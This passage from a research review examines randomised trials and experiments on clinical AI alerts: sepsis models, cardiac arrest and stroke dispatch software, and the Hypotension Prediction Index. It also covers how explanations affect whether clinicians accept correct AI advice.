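A small randomised study of Epic's alert at MetroHealth found a larger change. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that the study ran between August and December 2019, and that alerts for the 313 control patients were silenced but still recorded. The 285 patients with active alerts got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 in the control group. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control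 group. The active alerts also notified a pharmacist automatically, so the software may account for only part of the improvement.

Other attempts made less difference. Suttapanit, Dangprasert and colleagues (2022), in *The Ramathibodi early warning score as a sepsis screening tool*, found that patients did not get antibiotics sooner after a Bangkok emergency department adopted a new score. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (2023), a hospital switched automated reminders on and off in alternate weeks for patients whose clinicians had already agreed that sepsis was likely. The reminders got more patients the full set of early treatments on time, but the death rates in the two groups were 8.4% and 8.3%. This is evidence against expecting faster treatment to save many lives once a doctor has recognised sepsis. It is weaker evidence about alerts that clinicians dismiss,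 because the study did not enrol patients whose alerts were dismissed.

#### COMPOSER

COMPOSER is a deep-learning sepsis alert that goes to nurses, who decide whether to call a doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 sepsis patients seen at two San Diego emergency departments before the alert was introduced with 1,152 seen in the five months after. Of the later patients, 9.5% died. A statistical model had forecast 11.4% without the alert, so the estimated benefit is 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives.

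More than half of this benefit comes from the model's forecast that the death rate would have risen without the alert. The actual fall was only 0.8 points, from 10.3% before the alert. The forecast may be right, since the later period ran from December to April and the model allowed for seasonal effects, but the patients' ages and initial severity were about the same in both periods.

The improvements in treatment also look too small to explain the reduction in deaths. The share of patients who got the full set of recommended sepsis treatments was 5.0 percentage points higher than forecast. To account for the whole reduction, full treatment would have had to save nearly two in five of those additional patients. The alert could have helped in other ways, such as by speeding up treatment that would have counted as on time anyway. A benefit near the bottom of the confidence interval is easier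 to believe, particularly since deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

Boussina and colleagues also found that patients got antibiotics much sooner when the nurse promised to notify a doctor immediately. For a typical 80-year-old man, their model predicts a wait of 7.7 hours after that response and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. But the nurses presumably called the doctor about the patients who looked infected. The comparison between confirmed and unconfirmed TREWS alerts has the same weakness, though it is harder to see there.

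#### SCREEN

The largest randomised trial is SCREEN, which Yaseen Arabi and colleagues ran on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia from 2019 to 2021. Its alert used a rule instead of machine learning, firing when a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state. The alert ran on every ward but was hidden at first, and the wards switched to visible alerts in a random order. The protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, required both the bedside nurse and the physician to acknowledge each alert, but nurses and physicians each acknowledged alerts for just under three quarters of the flagged patients.

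HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports a reduction in deaths as the main result. The detailed figures for 60,055 patients from Critical Care Reviews are less clear. The ratios below are risk ratios for deaths and odds ratios for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Visible alerts | Hidden alerts | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
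| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Emergency resuscitation call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |
| New multidrug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |

Almost the same share of patients died with and without visible alerts. The 15% reduction appears only after adjustment, mainly because the wards got visible alerts later, when the pandemic had changed who was in hospital. On admission, 11.8% of patients in the visible-alert group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% in the other group. Some adjustment was necessary, and the researchers had planned it in advance. But it would be strange for an alert to prevent deaths while increasing resuscitation calls and dialysis, so the adjustment may not have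 fully removed the effect of the pandemic.

If the adjusted result is right, visible alerts saved about one life for every 206 patients admitted. This result is still the best randomised evidence that a sepsis alert can reduce deaths, but it is little help in estimating how many more lives the wards would have saved by answering the quarter of alerts that went unanswered.

#### Newer trials

More recent trials have also focused on treatment. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* tested a machine-learning warning in four children's emergency departments. Its main outcome was whether patients received antibiotics and fluids within an hour. In San Diego, from December 2024 to July 2025, researchers randomised 66 emergency physicians in a trial of a language model that checked sepsis care against the US quality standard in near real time. Adherence to the standard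 improved, according to HospiMedica's *AI System Enables Real-Time Sepsis Quality Assessment and Improves Adherence* (2026). Better adherence doesn't establish that fewer patients died, as the trial of automated reminders showed.

A trial that began in February 2026 is testing AI scores for sepsis and general deterioration. Its main outcome is the time until staff measure the patient's vital signs, according to its Syfrah listing, and the last measurements are due in December 2027. In another trial, researchers plan to randomise 25,668 emergency patients to four groups to test prompts for nurses and for prescribing clinicians. The trial excludes patients whose treatment is already under way, according to its Veeva registration, *sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients*. This exclusion should make the result more useful for estimating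 underuse, because a prompt can't speed up treatment that somebody has already ordered.

### The cost of unnecessary antibiotics

An estimate of lives lost to unanswered alerts covers only the patients with sepsis. If clinicians act on more alerts, they will also give antibiotics to more patients without sepsis. Boussina and colleagues didn't study those patients, and the TREWS researchers left overprescription to future work because they lacked a way to measure it.

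Doctors already treat many low-risk patients. In the San Diego group with possible sepsis and a low risk of shock, about 8,500 of 11,235 patients got antibiotics, but only 1,654 had sepsis. Not all the others were overtreated, since an infection can need antibiotics without causing the organ damage that defines sepsis. In the trial of automated reminders, about 69% of patients had negative cultures, but this does not mean they were all overtreated either, because a culture can miss a real infection.

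SCREEN gives some idea of the harm. Among patients who triggered an alert, 81% started new antibiotics when staff could see it, compared with 72% when they couldn't. The adjusted odds of *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics, were 30% higher with visible alerts. That is about 1.4 extra infections per 1,000 admissions, compared with roughly five fewer deaths if the adjusted mortality result is right. The fall in resistant bacteria is reassuring but hard to explain, since more antibiotics should normally increase resistance.

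The balance would be worse if a hospital treated every patient whose alert went unconfirmed. In the TREWS adoption data, the alerts that clinicians hadn't confirmed after three hours involved about five patients without sepsis for each patient with it. To save 19 lives among 1,000 patients with sepsis, the hospital would give unnecessary antibiotics to about 5,200 others. The policy would do more harm than good if more than about one in 270 of those others suffered harm as serious as a death.

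A doctor who examines the patient first can avoid many of those unnecessary courses. Under the same hourly assumption, a ten-minute delay for the examination would add between one and two deaths per 1,000 patients with sepsis, compared with 19 for a delay of 1.85 hours.

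## Trials in cardiac arrest, surgery, heart disease and stroke

A doctor who doubts a sepsis alert can usually take ten minutes to examine the patient. A dispatcher who gets a cardiac arrest alert has seconds and can't see the patient. An anaesthetist warned of falling blood pressure has two or three minutes. Researchers have run randomised trials of AI advice for dispatchers and anaesthetists, and in several they recorded whether staff acted on it.

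### Cardiac arrest calls

When someone's heart stops outside a hospital, early CPR from a bystander is among the things most likely to save them. The dispatcher has to recognize the cardiac arrest from the caller's description, then talk the caller through chest compressions.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analyzes emergency calls in Copenhagen. Every second, it recalculates the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far, and it shows a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen when the probability passes a threshold. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert. If they heeded it, they were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

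Between September 2018 and December 2019, the researchers randomised 5,242 calls that the software flagged as a possible arrest. The dispatcher saw the alert in about half of them, and the software only logged it in the rest. Most of the alerts were false. The researchers excluded the false alerts and some other calls, such as those in which a bystander had already started CPR, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

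| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time from start of call to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant (P = .15 for recognition). The software recognised arrests faster than the dispatchers did, but seeing its alerts made them little or no faster. They recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when it was hidden.

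The trial had little room to show an improvement in recognition. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, the gap between software and dispatchers in their earlier research. But they could randomise only arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those unaided, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. The arrests that the software detects also seem to be easier for dispatchers to recognise. Across all 1,110 arrests in the calls it processed, including those it missed, dispatchers recognised 77.5% and the software 85.0%. A modest benefit remains possible, since a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in the trial runs from 2 points worse to 7 points better.

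The same dispatchers handled both kinds of call, so they may have learned from the alerts and applied what they learned to calls where the alert was hidden. That would have made the two groups look more alike.

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers didn't comply with the alerts, and regretted not having trained them more. The nearly identical reaction times support the conclusion about compliance. But the researchers didn't publish the share of alerts that dispatchers heeded, though they logged it. They didn't measure trust either, so the trial can't show whether dispatchers disbelieved the alerts or were concentrating on the caller and barely looked at them.

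#### The price of heeding every alert

Dispatchers missed 54 of the 654 arrests, 22 with the alert on screen and 32 with it hidden. If they had acted on every alert, they would have caught all 54, but they would also have acted on 4,283 false alerts. They had already sent a full cardiac arrest response to most of those calls. Acting on every alert would have meant upgrading the other 1,519 to a full response, about 28 for each additional arrest caught.

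The software's positive predictive value was 17.8%, but this overstates how useful its alerts were to a dispatcher who disagreed with them. Dispatchers disagreed with the alert in 1,573 calls (54 missed arrests and 1,519 false alerts), and the patient was in cardiac arrest in 3.4% of these. By the same threshold rule as for antibiotics, a full response to these calls is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching one arrest outweighs the burden of 28 unnecessary responses.

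Nobody measured whether the alerts saved lives, so the benefit of detecting an arrest has to be assumed. The table shows how the estimated harm from underuse changes with that assumption.

| Assumed gain in survival when a dispatcher recognises a missed arrest | Lives saved among the 54 | Extra full responses per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 1.1 | 1,400 |
| 5 percentage points | 2.7 | 560 |
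| 10 percentage points | 5.4 | 280 |

The lower rows may be optimistic, because recognition doesn't always lead to CPR. Dispatchers gave CPR instructions in only 69% of the arrests they recognised. At that rate, recognising all 54 missed arrests would have led to instructions for about 37 more callers, with 41 extra responses for each. But the table leaves out the 600 arrests that dispatchers did recognise, which they could have acted on about 20 seconds sooner.

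The extra responses come to about three a day for a service that covers 1.8 million people, or would have come to four if the servers hadn't been down for a quarter of the calls. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that they would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. Physician-staffed vehicles could face a proportionally larger burden, since a service presumably has fewer of them, and one that is out on a false alarm can't go to a real arrest. The extra responses still look justified for a service with vehicles to spare, if recognition improves survival by something like 5 percentage points. They would be much harder to justify where patients already queue for ambulances.

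Dispatchers in the trial also had only two options, to ignore the alert or to send everything. A third would be to ask the caller again whether the patient is breathing normally. That takes a few seconds, so it makes sense even when the alert is right only 3.4% of the time. It won't catch every arrest, because callers can misjudge breathing. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) summarises a later analysis in which reports of normal breathing were among the common reasons that the Copenhagen software itself missed arrests.

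### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

Lee and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found only two randomised trials of AI in emergency dispatch. One is the Copenhagen trial. In the other, dispatchers usually followed the AI's advice.

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in two Swedish regions. It covered situations in which an ambulance became free while several low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher pressed a button to compare the patients, and in a randomly chosen half of these situations, the screen marked the one with the highest predicted risk. The dispatcher conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and decided which patient to send the ambulance to.

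The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who turned out to have the worst vital signs, or tied for the worst, as measured by NEWS2. Over 1,245 situations, dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the advice and 62.5% without it. Random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time, so the advice nearly doubled the dispatchers' margin over chance.

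Spangler and colleagues reported how often dispatchers followed the advice. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the marked patient in 80.9% of situations, compared with 54.0% when they couldn't see the marking, so the advice probably changed about a quarter of their decisions. The researchers estimated that dispatchers would have been right 72.2% of the time if they had always followed it. By that estimate, they gained about 6 percentage points in accuracy from the advice and missed another 4 by overriding it.

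The result is fragile. The odds ratio for a correct choice was 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63. Spangler and colleagues report that changing the random seed used to fill in missing vital signs could make the result non-significant. They also stopped the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 situations because one of the researchers needed the results for a doctoral thesis. Lee and colleagues rated the trial's risk of bias as high, compared with "some concerns" for the Copenhagen trial.

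One flaw in the trial is that the researchers excluded 350 comparisons, nearly all because the dispatcher ran another comparison with the same patient before sending an ambulance. In 200 of the 350, the software had assigned the first comparison to the group without advice. Spangler and colleagues suspect that some dispatchers reran the comparison hoping to get the advice, which is hard to reconcile with a general mistrust of AI.

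They also found no statistically significant change in how often dispatchers followed the advice over almost four years, and took this as a sign that trust hadn't worn off. But the estimated odds of following the advice fell by about 2% a month (P = .07). If that decline is real, the odds more than halved over the whole trial.

Several differences could explain why the Swedish dispatchers took the advice when the Danish ones apparently didn't. The Swedes had asked for it by pressing a button, and other staff were answering the calls. An ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway, so wrong advice didn't send out an extra vehicle. They also had more to gain, since their own choices were only 7 points better than chance, whereas the Danes already recognised nine in ten of the arrests in their trial. Two trials can't show which of these differences mattered most. Nurses had also already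 judged all the Swedish patients to be low priority, and dispatchers might respond differently to advice about a patient who could die within minutes.

### Stroke and heart attack calls

A dispatcher who recognises a stroke can send the patient straight to a hospital able to reopen the blocked artery. *Associations between emergency call stroke triage and pre-hospital delay* covers 3,546 Danish patients who called within three hours of their first symptoms. Dispatchers recognised the stroke in about 75% of them. After adjustment, these patients reached hospital 33 minutes sooner than those whose strokes dispatchers missed. They were also more likely to have treatment to restore blood flow (49.6% against 41.6%).

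The study was observational, and a stroke that is obvious over the phone is also obvious to the ambulance crew and the hospital. The analysis adjusted for severity, but a mild stroke with slurred speech is easier to recognise than an equally mild one with dizziness. The 33-minute difference is therefore probably more than an alert could save. Among patients who received the treatment, the difference was 13 minutes.

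AI could plausibly help with the quarter of strokes that dispatchers miss. NeuroNews' *AI tool outperforms human emergency call handlers in identifying stroke* reports that, in a test on calls to a Copenhagen medical helpline in 2021, software identified 63% of strokes and call handlers identified 52.7%. The software's positive predictive value was also higher, at 24.9% against 17.1%. This is a better starting point than that of the cardiac arrest software, which caught more arrests than dispatchers did only by raising far more false alarms.

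Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, looked at calls that operators in Bergen, Norway, had got wrong. Their model combines a transcript of the call with the patient's medical history and prescriptions. It identified 9 of 14 strokes that the operators had missed, but cleared only 9 of 41 patients whom they had wrongly suspected of having a stroke.

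Fourteen missed strokes are too few for a reliable estimate, and far fewer of the model's positive results would be correct on live calls. On a set of 2,980 calls, 23% of which were about strokes, the model had a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 79.6%, and just over half of its positive results were correct. But Bergen's emergency centre handles about 56,000 medical calls a year, and the area has around 650 diagnosed strokes. If 1% of calls were about strokes, the model would correctly flag about 450 a year and wrongly flag about 11,300, a positive predictive value of 4%. Iversen and colleagues hadn't yet tuned the cut-off, and a stricter one would reduce false alarms but miss more strokes.

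Call handlers saw no advice in either study, so neither shows whether they would have followed it. Lee and colleagues found no randomised trial of AI advice to dispatchers about strokes or heart attacks. They did find one model that sorts callers with chest pain by risk and another that predicts several urgent conditions, including heart attack, but researchers had tested both only on past calls.

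### Low blood pressure during surgery

Anaesthetic drugs often lower blood pressure, and patients whose pressure falls too far are more likely to have kidney or heart damage afterwards. The Hypotension Prediction Index, sold by Edwards Lifesciences, analyses the pressure wave from a catheter in the patient's artery. It gives a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that mean arterial pressure will soon fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute, and alerts the anaesthetist at 85.

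The trials mostly measure hypotension (low blood pressure) as a time-weighted average, which combines how far and for how long the pressure fell below 65 mmHg. A patient who spends 10 minutes at 60 mmHg during a 200-minute operation has an average of 5 × 10 / 200, or 0.25 mmHg.

In 2020, Maheshwari and colleagues reported a trial of the index in 214 patients. Median hypotension was 0.14 mmHg both with and without it. Clinicians left about half of the alerts untreated. The researchers suggested that the warnings came too late, that the treatment instructions were too complicated, or that clinicians ignored the alerts. The manufacturer has since redesigned the alerts.

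#### Why the benefit in treated episodes is weak evidence

Maheshwari and colleagues found less hypotension when they looked only at episodes in which clinicians had intervened. The reduction was 57%, according to Tsoumpa, Kyttari and colleagues (2021) in *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*. The researchers had randomised patients to have the index or not, but clinicians then chose which alerts to treat, so this result does not establish that the index works or that anaesthetists only need to obey it.

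That choice can create an apparent benefit even if treatment does nothing. Suppose half of the alerts come before a slow, mild fall in pressure that lasts one minute, and half before a sudden fall that lasts three. Anaesthetists have time to treat only the slow ones. The treated episodes then last one minute, while episodes in the group without the index, which has the same mixture, last an average of two, so treatment appears to have halved the duration of hypotension.

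The overall result suggests that something like this happened. If half of the episodes had 57% less hypotension than usual and the two trial groups still had equal results, the untreated half must have had considerably more than usual. This arithmetic is approximate because the trial reported medians. Ignoring an alert doesn't lower a patient's blood pressure any more than having no alert would, so the untreated episodes were probably worse from the start. The same objection applies to the comparison between confirmed and unconfirmed TREWS alerts.

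#### A trial with a treatment protocol

In a trial of 99 patients in Athens, Tsoumpa and colleagues required anaesthetists in the index group to act immediately whenever the score passed 85. A second screen showed measurements that indicated the cause, and the anaesthetists followed a protocol to choose between fluid, a drug to tighten the blood vessels and a drug to strengthen the heartbeat. An observer in the operating theatre recorded their responses. The anaesthetists treated 91% of the alerts. They did not act on the rest mostly because they had already started treatment, because the surgeon was causing a brief drop in blood pressure, or because of alarm fatigue.

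| Median per patient | With the index and protocol | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Time-weighted average hypotension | 0.16 mmHg | 0.50 mmHg |
| Time with low blood pressure | 9 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Time with high blood pressure (above 100 mmHg) | 24 minutes | 11 minutes |

Patients spent much less time with low blood pressure, but about twice as long with high blood pressure. Tsoumpa and colleagues thought anaesthetists had probably overtreated some patients, perhaps by responding to drops that would have resolved by themselves, which would be overreliance.

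The different results of the two trials may reflect differences in usual care as well as in response rates to the alerts, which were 91% in Athens and about half in the trial by Maheshwari and colleagues. Under usual care, patients' hypotension was 0.50 mmHg in Athens and 0.14 mmHg in the other trial, where Maheshwari and colleagues had told clinicians to avoid low pressure in both groups. With the index, the protocol and near-total compliance, the Athens anaesthetists reduced hypotension to 0.16 mmHg, roughly the level the other trial achieved without the index. The alerts may help mainly where anaesthetists would otherwise tolerate more low pressure, regardless of how many alerts they answer.

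#### Whether the index adds anything to blood pressure

An anaesthetist could also reasonably ignore the index if the ordinary monitor gives the same warning. Critics argue that the index mostly reflects the current blood pressure, and that the way data were selected to develop and validate it exaggerated its accuracy.

*The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compared the index with simple pressure alarms in 91 patients in Amsterdam. The anaesthetists couldn't see the index, and the researchers excluded alerts when a sudden rise in pressure suggested that someone had treated the patient.

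| Alert | Average warning before hypotension | Alerts followed by hypotension |
|---|---|---|
| Index reaches 85 | 2.4 minutes | 31% |
| Index stays at 85 or above for 40 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 56% |
| Mean pressure falls below 72 mmHg | 2.2 minutes | 27% |
| Mean pressure falls below 75 mmHg | 3.5 minutes | 20% |

Each alert missed no more than about 3% of hypotensive episodes. The index was clearly better only when it had to stay high for 40 seconds before alerting, which filters out brief fluctuations. When the researchers applied the same 40-second rule to the pressure alarms, the difference largely disappeared. An ordinary monitor with a slightly higher alarm limit and a short delay might therefore work as well, although Rellum and colleagues note that no trial has tested this yet.

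Given these figures, not all the untreated alerts in the 2020 trial can be counted as underuse. If only 31% of alerts at a score of 85 come before real hypotension, anaesthetists who treated half the alerts could in principle have treated every correct one, though they probably weren't that accurate.

#### Effects on patients

*Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* (Felippe, Pinho and colleagues, 2025) combined 11 randomised trials with 789 patients, including the two trials described above. On average, patients whose anaesthetists used the index spent 16 fewer minutes with low blood pressure (95% confidence interval 7 to 26), though the results varied widely between trials. Rellum and colleagues note that the trials have generally found a reduction as long as clinicians acted on enough of the alerts.

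That benefit hasn't yet led to better outcomes that patients would notice. Felippe and colleagues found no significant difference in length of stay or kidney injury. The risk ratio for kidney injury was 0.81 (confidence interval 0.48 to 1.36), so the index could roughly halve the risk or raise it by about a third. A newer trial by Habicher and colleagues, described in *Year in Review 2025*, randomised 150 patients having lung surgery and started treatment earlier, at a score of 70. The index group had fewer and shorter episodes of low blood pressure, but five of its 75 patients had kidney injury, compared with three of 71 in the other group.

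An anaesthetist who ignores a correct alert may therefore do the patient no lasting harm. Low blood pressure may be partly a sign of frailty or a difficult operation, in which case correcting it wouldn't remove the risk from those causes. But the trials are far too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Reliably detecting a fall in kidney injury from 5% to 4% would require more than 13,000 patients.

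## Choosing explanations that help clinicians accept correct advice

The Athens anaesthetists had a second screen that explained the likely cause of each warning, but their protocol also required them to act. The trial therefore can't show whether the explanations made any difference.

In experiments that vary the explanation, clinicians tend to rate explained advice as more useful but usually accept little more of it. Explanations that give the clinician something to check have had more promising results.

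### Kinds of explanation

| Explanation | Example | What the clinician can check |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements behind the score | Breathing rate 24, kidney function worse since yesterday | Whether the values are right and whether something else explains them |
| Highlighted image region | A coloured patch over part of a chest X-ray | Whether that area looks abnormal |
| Similar past patients | Of 100 similar patients, 20 had sepsis | Very little at the bedside |
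| Validation evidence | At this hospital, 20% of alerts are right | Whether the figure is recent and local |
| Written reasoning | A paragraph that leads from the symptoms to a diagnosis | Each stated fact and each step |
| Citations | A guideline passage beside the answer | Whether the passage supports the answer |

The first kind of explanation estimates how far each measurement moved this patient's score from the average. SHAP, a common method, divides the total difference from the average among all the inputs. A heatmap does much the same for an image by colouring the areas that most affected the result. Both describe how the model reached its output, not what is wrong with the patient. For example, a fast pulse can add a lot to a sepsis score even when its cause is harmless.

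Validation evidence is the same for every patient, so it can help staff decide whether the system is worth their attention, but not whether a particular alert is right.

### One sepsis alert explained in two ways

Suppose a patient, like the one flagged on the ward at two in the morning, has no fever and looks well. She is 74 and had a hip operation two days ago, and 20% of the system's alerts are right.

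One display lists the measurements behind the alert. Her breathing rate is 24, up from 16 at ten o'clock, and her creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, has nearly doubled since yesterday. The doctor can count her breaths in half a minute, then look at the drug chart for a painkiller that might explain the kidney result. Suppose the warning signs survive this check in 80% of flagged patients with sepsis and 30% of those without it. If they survive, the odds of sepsis rise from 0.25 (4 to 1 against) to

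(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.8 / 0.3) = 0.67

or a probability of 40%. If they don't, the probability falls to about 7%. With a treatment threshold of 10%, the check decides whether she gets antibiotics. It adds information because the model had only the recorded values and didn't know how the nurse had counted or why the creatinine rose.

The other display shows that 20 of the 100 most similar past patients had sepsis. The doctor can read that in five seconds, and it is a good reason not to dismiss the alert just because the patient looks well. But it gives the doctor nothing to check, so if someone entered the wrong breathing rate and the software picked the wrong 100 patients, the doctor couldn't tell from the display.

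The list of measurements is more useful to a doctor who can reach the bedside, while the comparison with similar patients may be more useful to one covering three wards, because 20% is enough to justify phoning to request a blood test.

### When checking is worth the time

A clinician who gets an alert can ignore it, accept it unchecked, or check it first. As before, let p be the probability that the alert is right, B the benefit of treating a patient with the condition and H the harm of treating one without it. Let C be the cost of checking, which is mostly the harm to other patients who have to wait. If the check is perfect, the average results are

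- ignore: 0
- accept unchecked: pB − (1 − p)H
- check, then treat only if the alert is right: pB − C

Checking is better than ignoring when C is less than pB, and better than accepting unchecked when C is less than (1 − p)H.

In the Texas emergency departments, 7.6% of the first Epic model's alerts were right. If B is again nine times H, accepting every alert would do net harm (0.68H − 0.92H = −0.24H). If a check means ten minutes of searching the record, and that burden equals 0.9H, ignoring the alert is the best of the three options. If an explanation reduces the burden to 0.3H, checking produces a net benefit of 0.38H, and the patients with sepsis get treated without any change in the clinician's trust in the system.

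The same arithmetic shows why persuasion is a poor substitute. Suppose an explanation leads clinicians to accept a share *a* of all alerts, right and wrong alike. The average result is then

a × [pB − (1 − p)H] − C

where C is now the cost of reading the explanation. This can never be better than both accepting everything and ignoring everything. A persuasive explanation can still improve on current practice if the advice is usually worth following and clinicians reject most of it, but an instruction to follow the advice would do more good and take less time to read.

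Checks are imperfect in practice, and a tired doctor may not have even half a minute to do one. Lack of time kept emergency staff from exploring the measurements behind TREWS alerts.

### Effects on stated trust

Two experiments used the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. It learned from past intensive care records, sorting patients into 750 groups and estimating which of 25 dose combinations gave each group the best chance of survival.

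In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to treat four real cases on screen while thinking aloud. The clinicians had no AI for the first case. For the next three, they saw an AI recommendation alone, then one with a chart of the five most influential measurements, then one with a ranking of five possible treatments.

On seven-point scales, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points higher for usefulness and 1.08 points higher for its effect on their confidence with the chart than without it. But they chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time with either display, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation, a difference of about two of the 24 decisions per display. Practice may explain some of the increase in ratings, because every participant saw the displays in the same order.

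The 42% doesn't measure underuse, because the researchers chose cases where the AI disagreed with what most clinicians had done, and nobody knows which treatment was right.

The think-aloud recordings suggest that the chart changed so little because it showed why the software had put the patient in a particular group, but not why that group should get a particular treatment. One participant couldn't see why a low urea result would favour fluids over vasopressors, and decided against the advice. Another described the extra mental effort of guessing where the recommendations came from. Participants also rated the cases as harder when they had the ranked treatments than when they had no AI, so these explanations may have increased the effort of checking the advice. Eleven of the 24 said they wanted more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan, which the display couldn't provide.

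In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test with 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 cases. They had no advice for some cases, and for the rest they saw other doctors' doses, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a simple list of influential measurements.

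| Compared with no advice | Average change in fluid dose | Average change in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml an hour | 0.04 mcg/kg/min |
| AI's doses | 90 ml an hour | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 ml an hour | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no further effect. These figures count changes in either direction, so they don't show how much of the change was towards the AI's dose. Doctors spent 79 seconds per case with the plain advice and 83 with the explained advice, a difference that could be due to chance, so they may have hardly read the explanation. Several commented that the measurements it listed made no physiological sense.

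Nagendran and colleagues also asked the doctors how useful they had found the explanations, but these ratings didn't predict how closely the doctors had followed the explained advice. A hospital that chooses a display by staff ratings could therefore easily pick one that has no effect on their decisions. Ratings can even rise for an explanation with no content. Chanda and colleagues mention an experiment in which non-experts trusted a language model's answers more when they included citations, even if the citations were chosen at random.

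### Effects on accepting correct advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested heatmap explanations on 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Their diagnostic accuracy was 73.0% without AI. A reasonably accurate AI raised it by 2.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2) when they saw only its predictions, and by 4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) when they also saw heatmaps. The heatmaps may account for the 1.5-point difference, but the intervals overlap so much that chance could easily explain it.

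Surgeons gained just as little from highlighted brain scans. In one of the better studies covered by the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when highlighting was added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (16%) at low risk of bias.

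The kind of explanation may matter less than designers hope. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants diagnosed strep throat remotely using an AI's advice along with its performance figures, its most influential inputs, or similar examples. Average sensitivity was between 0.60 and 0.62 in all three groups. It was 0.10 when participants used a standard clinical rule, but that comparison can't separate the benefit of the explanations from that of the AI's advice.

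#### Written reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 101 US radiologists were given 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, now an old model, with little or no explanation, with written step-by-step reasoning, or as the first item in a list of five possible diagnoses.

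Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw only its diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The researchers conclude that reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors. But GPT-4 also got 80% of the cases right instead of 75% when it had to write out its reasoning, so better advice could account for much of the gain. The radiologists' advantage remained statistically significant after one adjustment for the model's accuracy, but not when the researchers kept only cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong.

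The figures for correct advice are more relevant to underuse. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were right, radiologists gave the model's diagnosis 90.8% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 90.1% without it. There was little room for improvement, and those percentages include cases the radiologists would have got right alone. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained errors, they gave the model's diagnosis 94.0% of the time. They seem to have judged the diagnosis by their own reading of the scan and paid little attention to the model's reasoning.

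#### Citations

The August 2026 experiment by Chanda and colleagues provides the best evidence that checking an explanation is associated with accepting correct advice. In the experiment, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited. They had to judge whether each passage supported the answer before they could keep or change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

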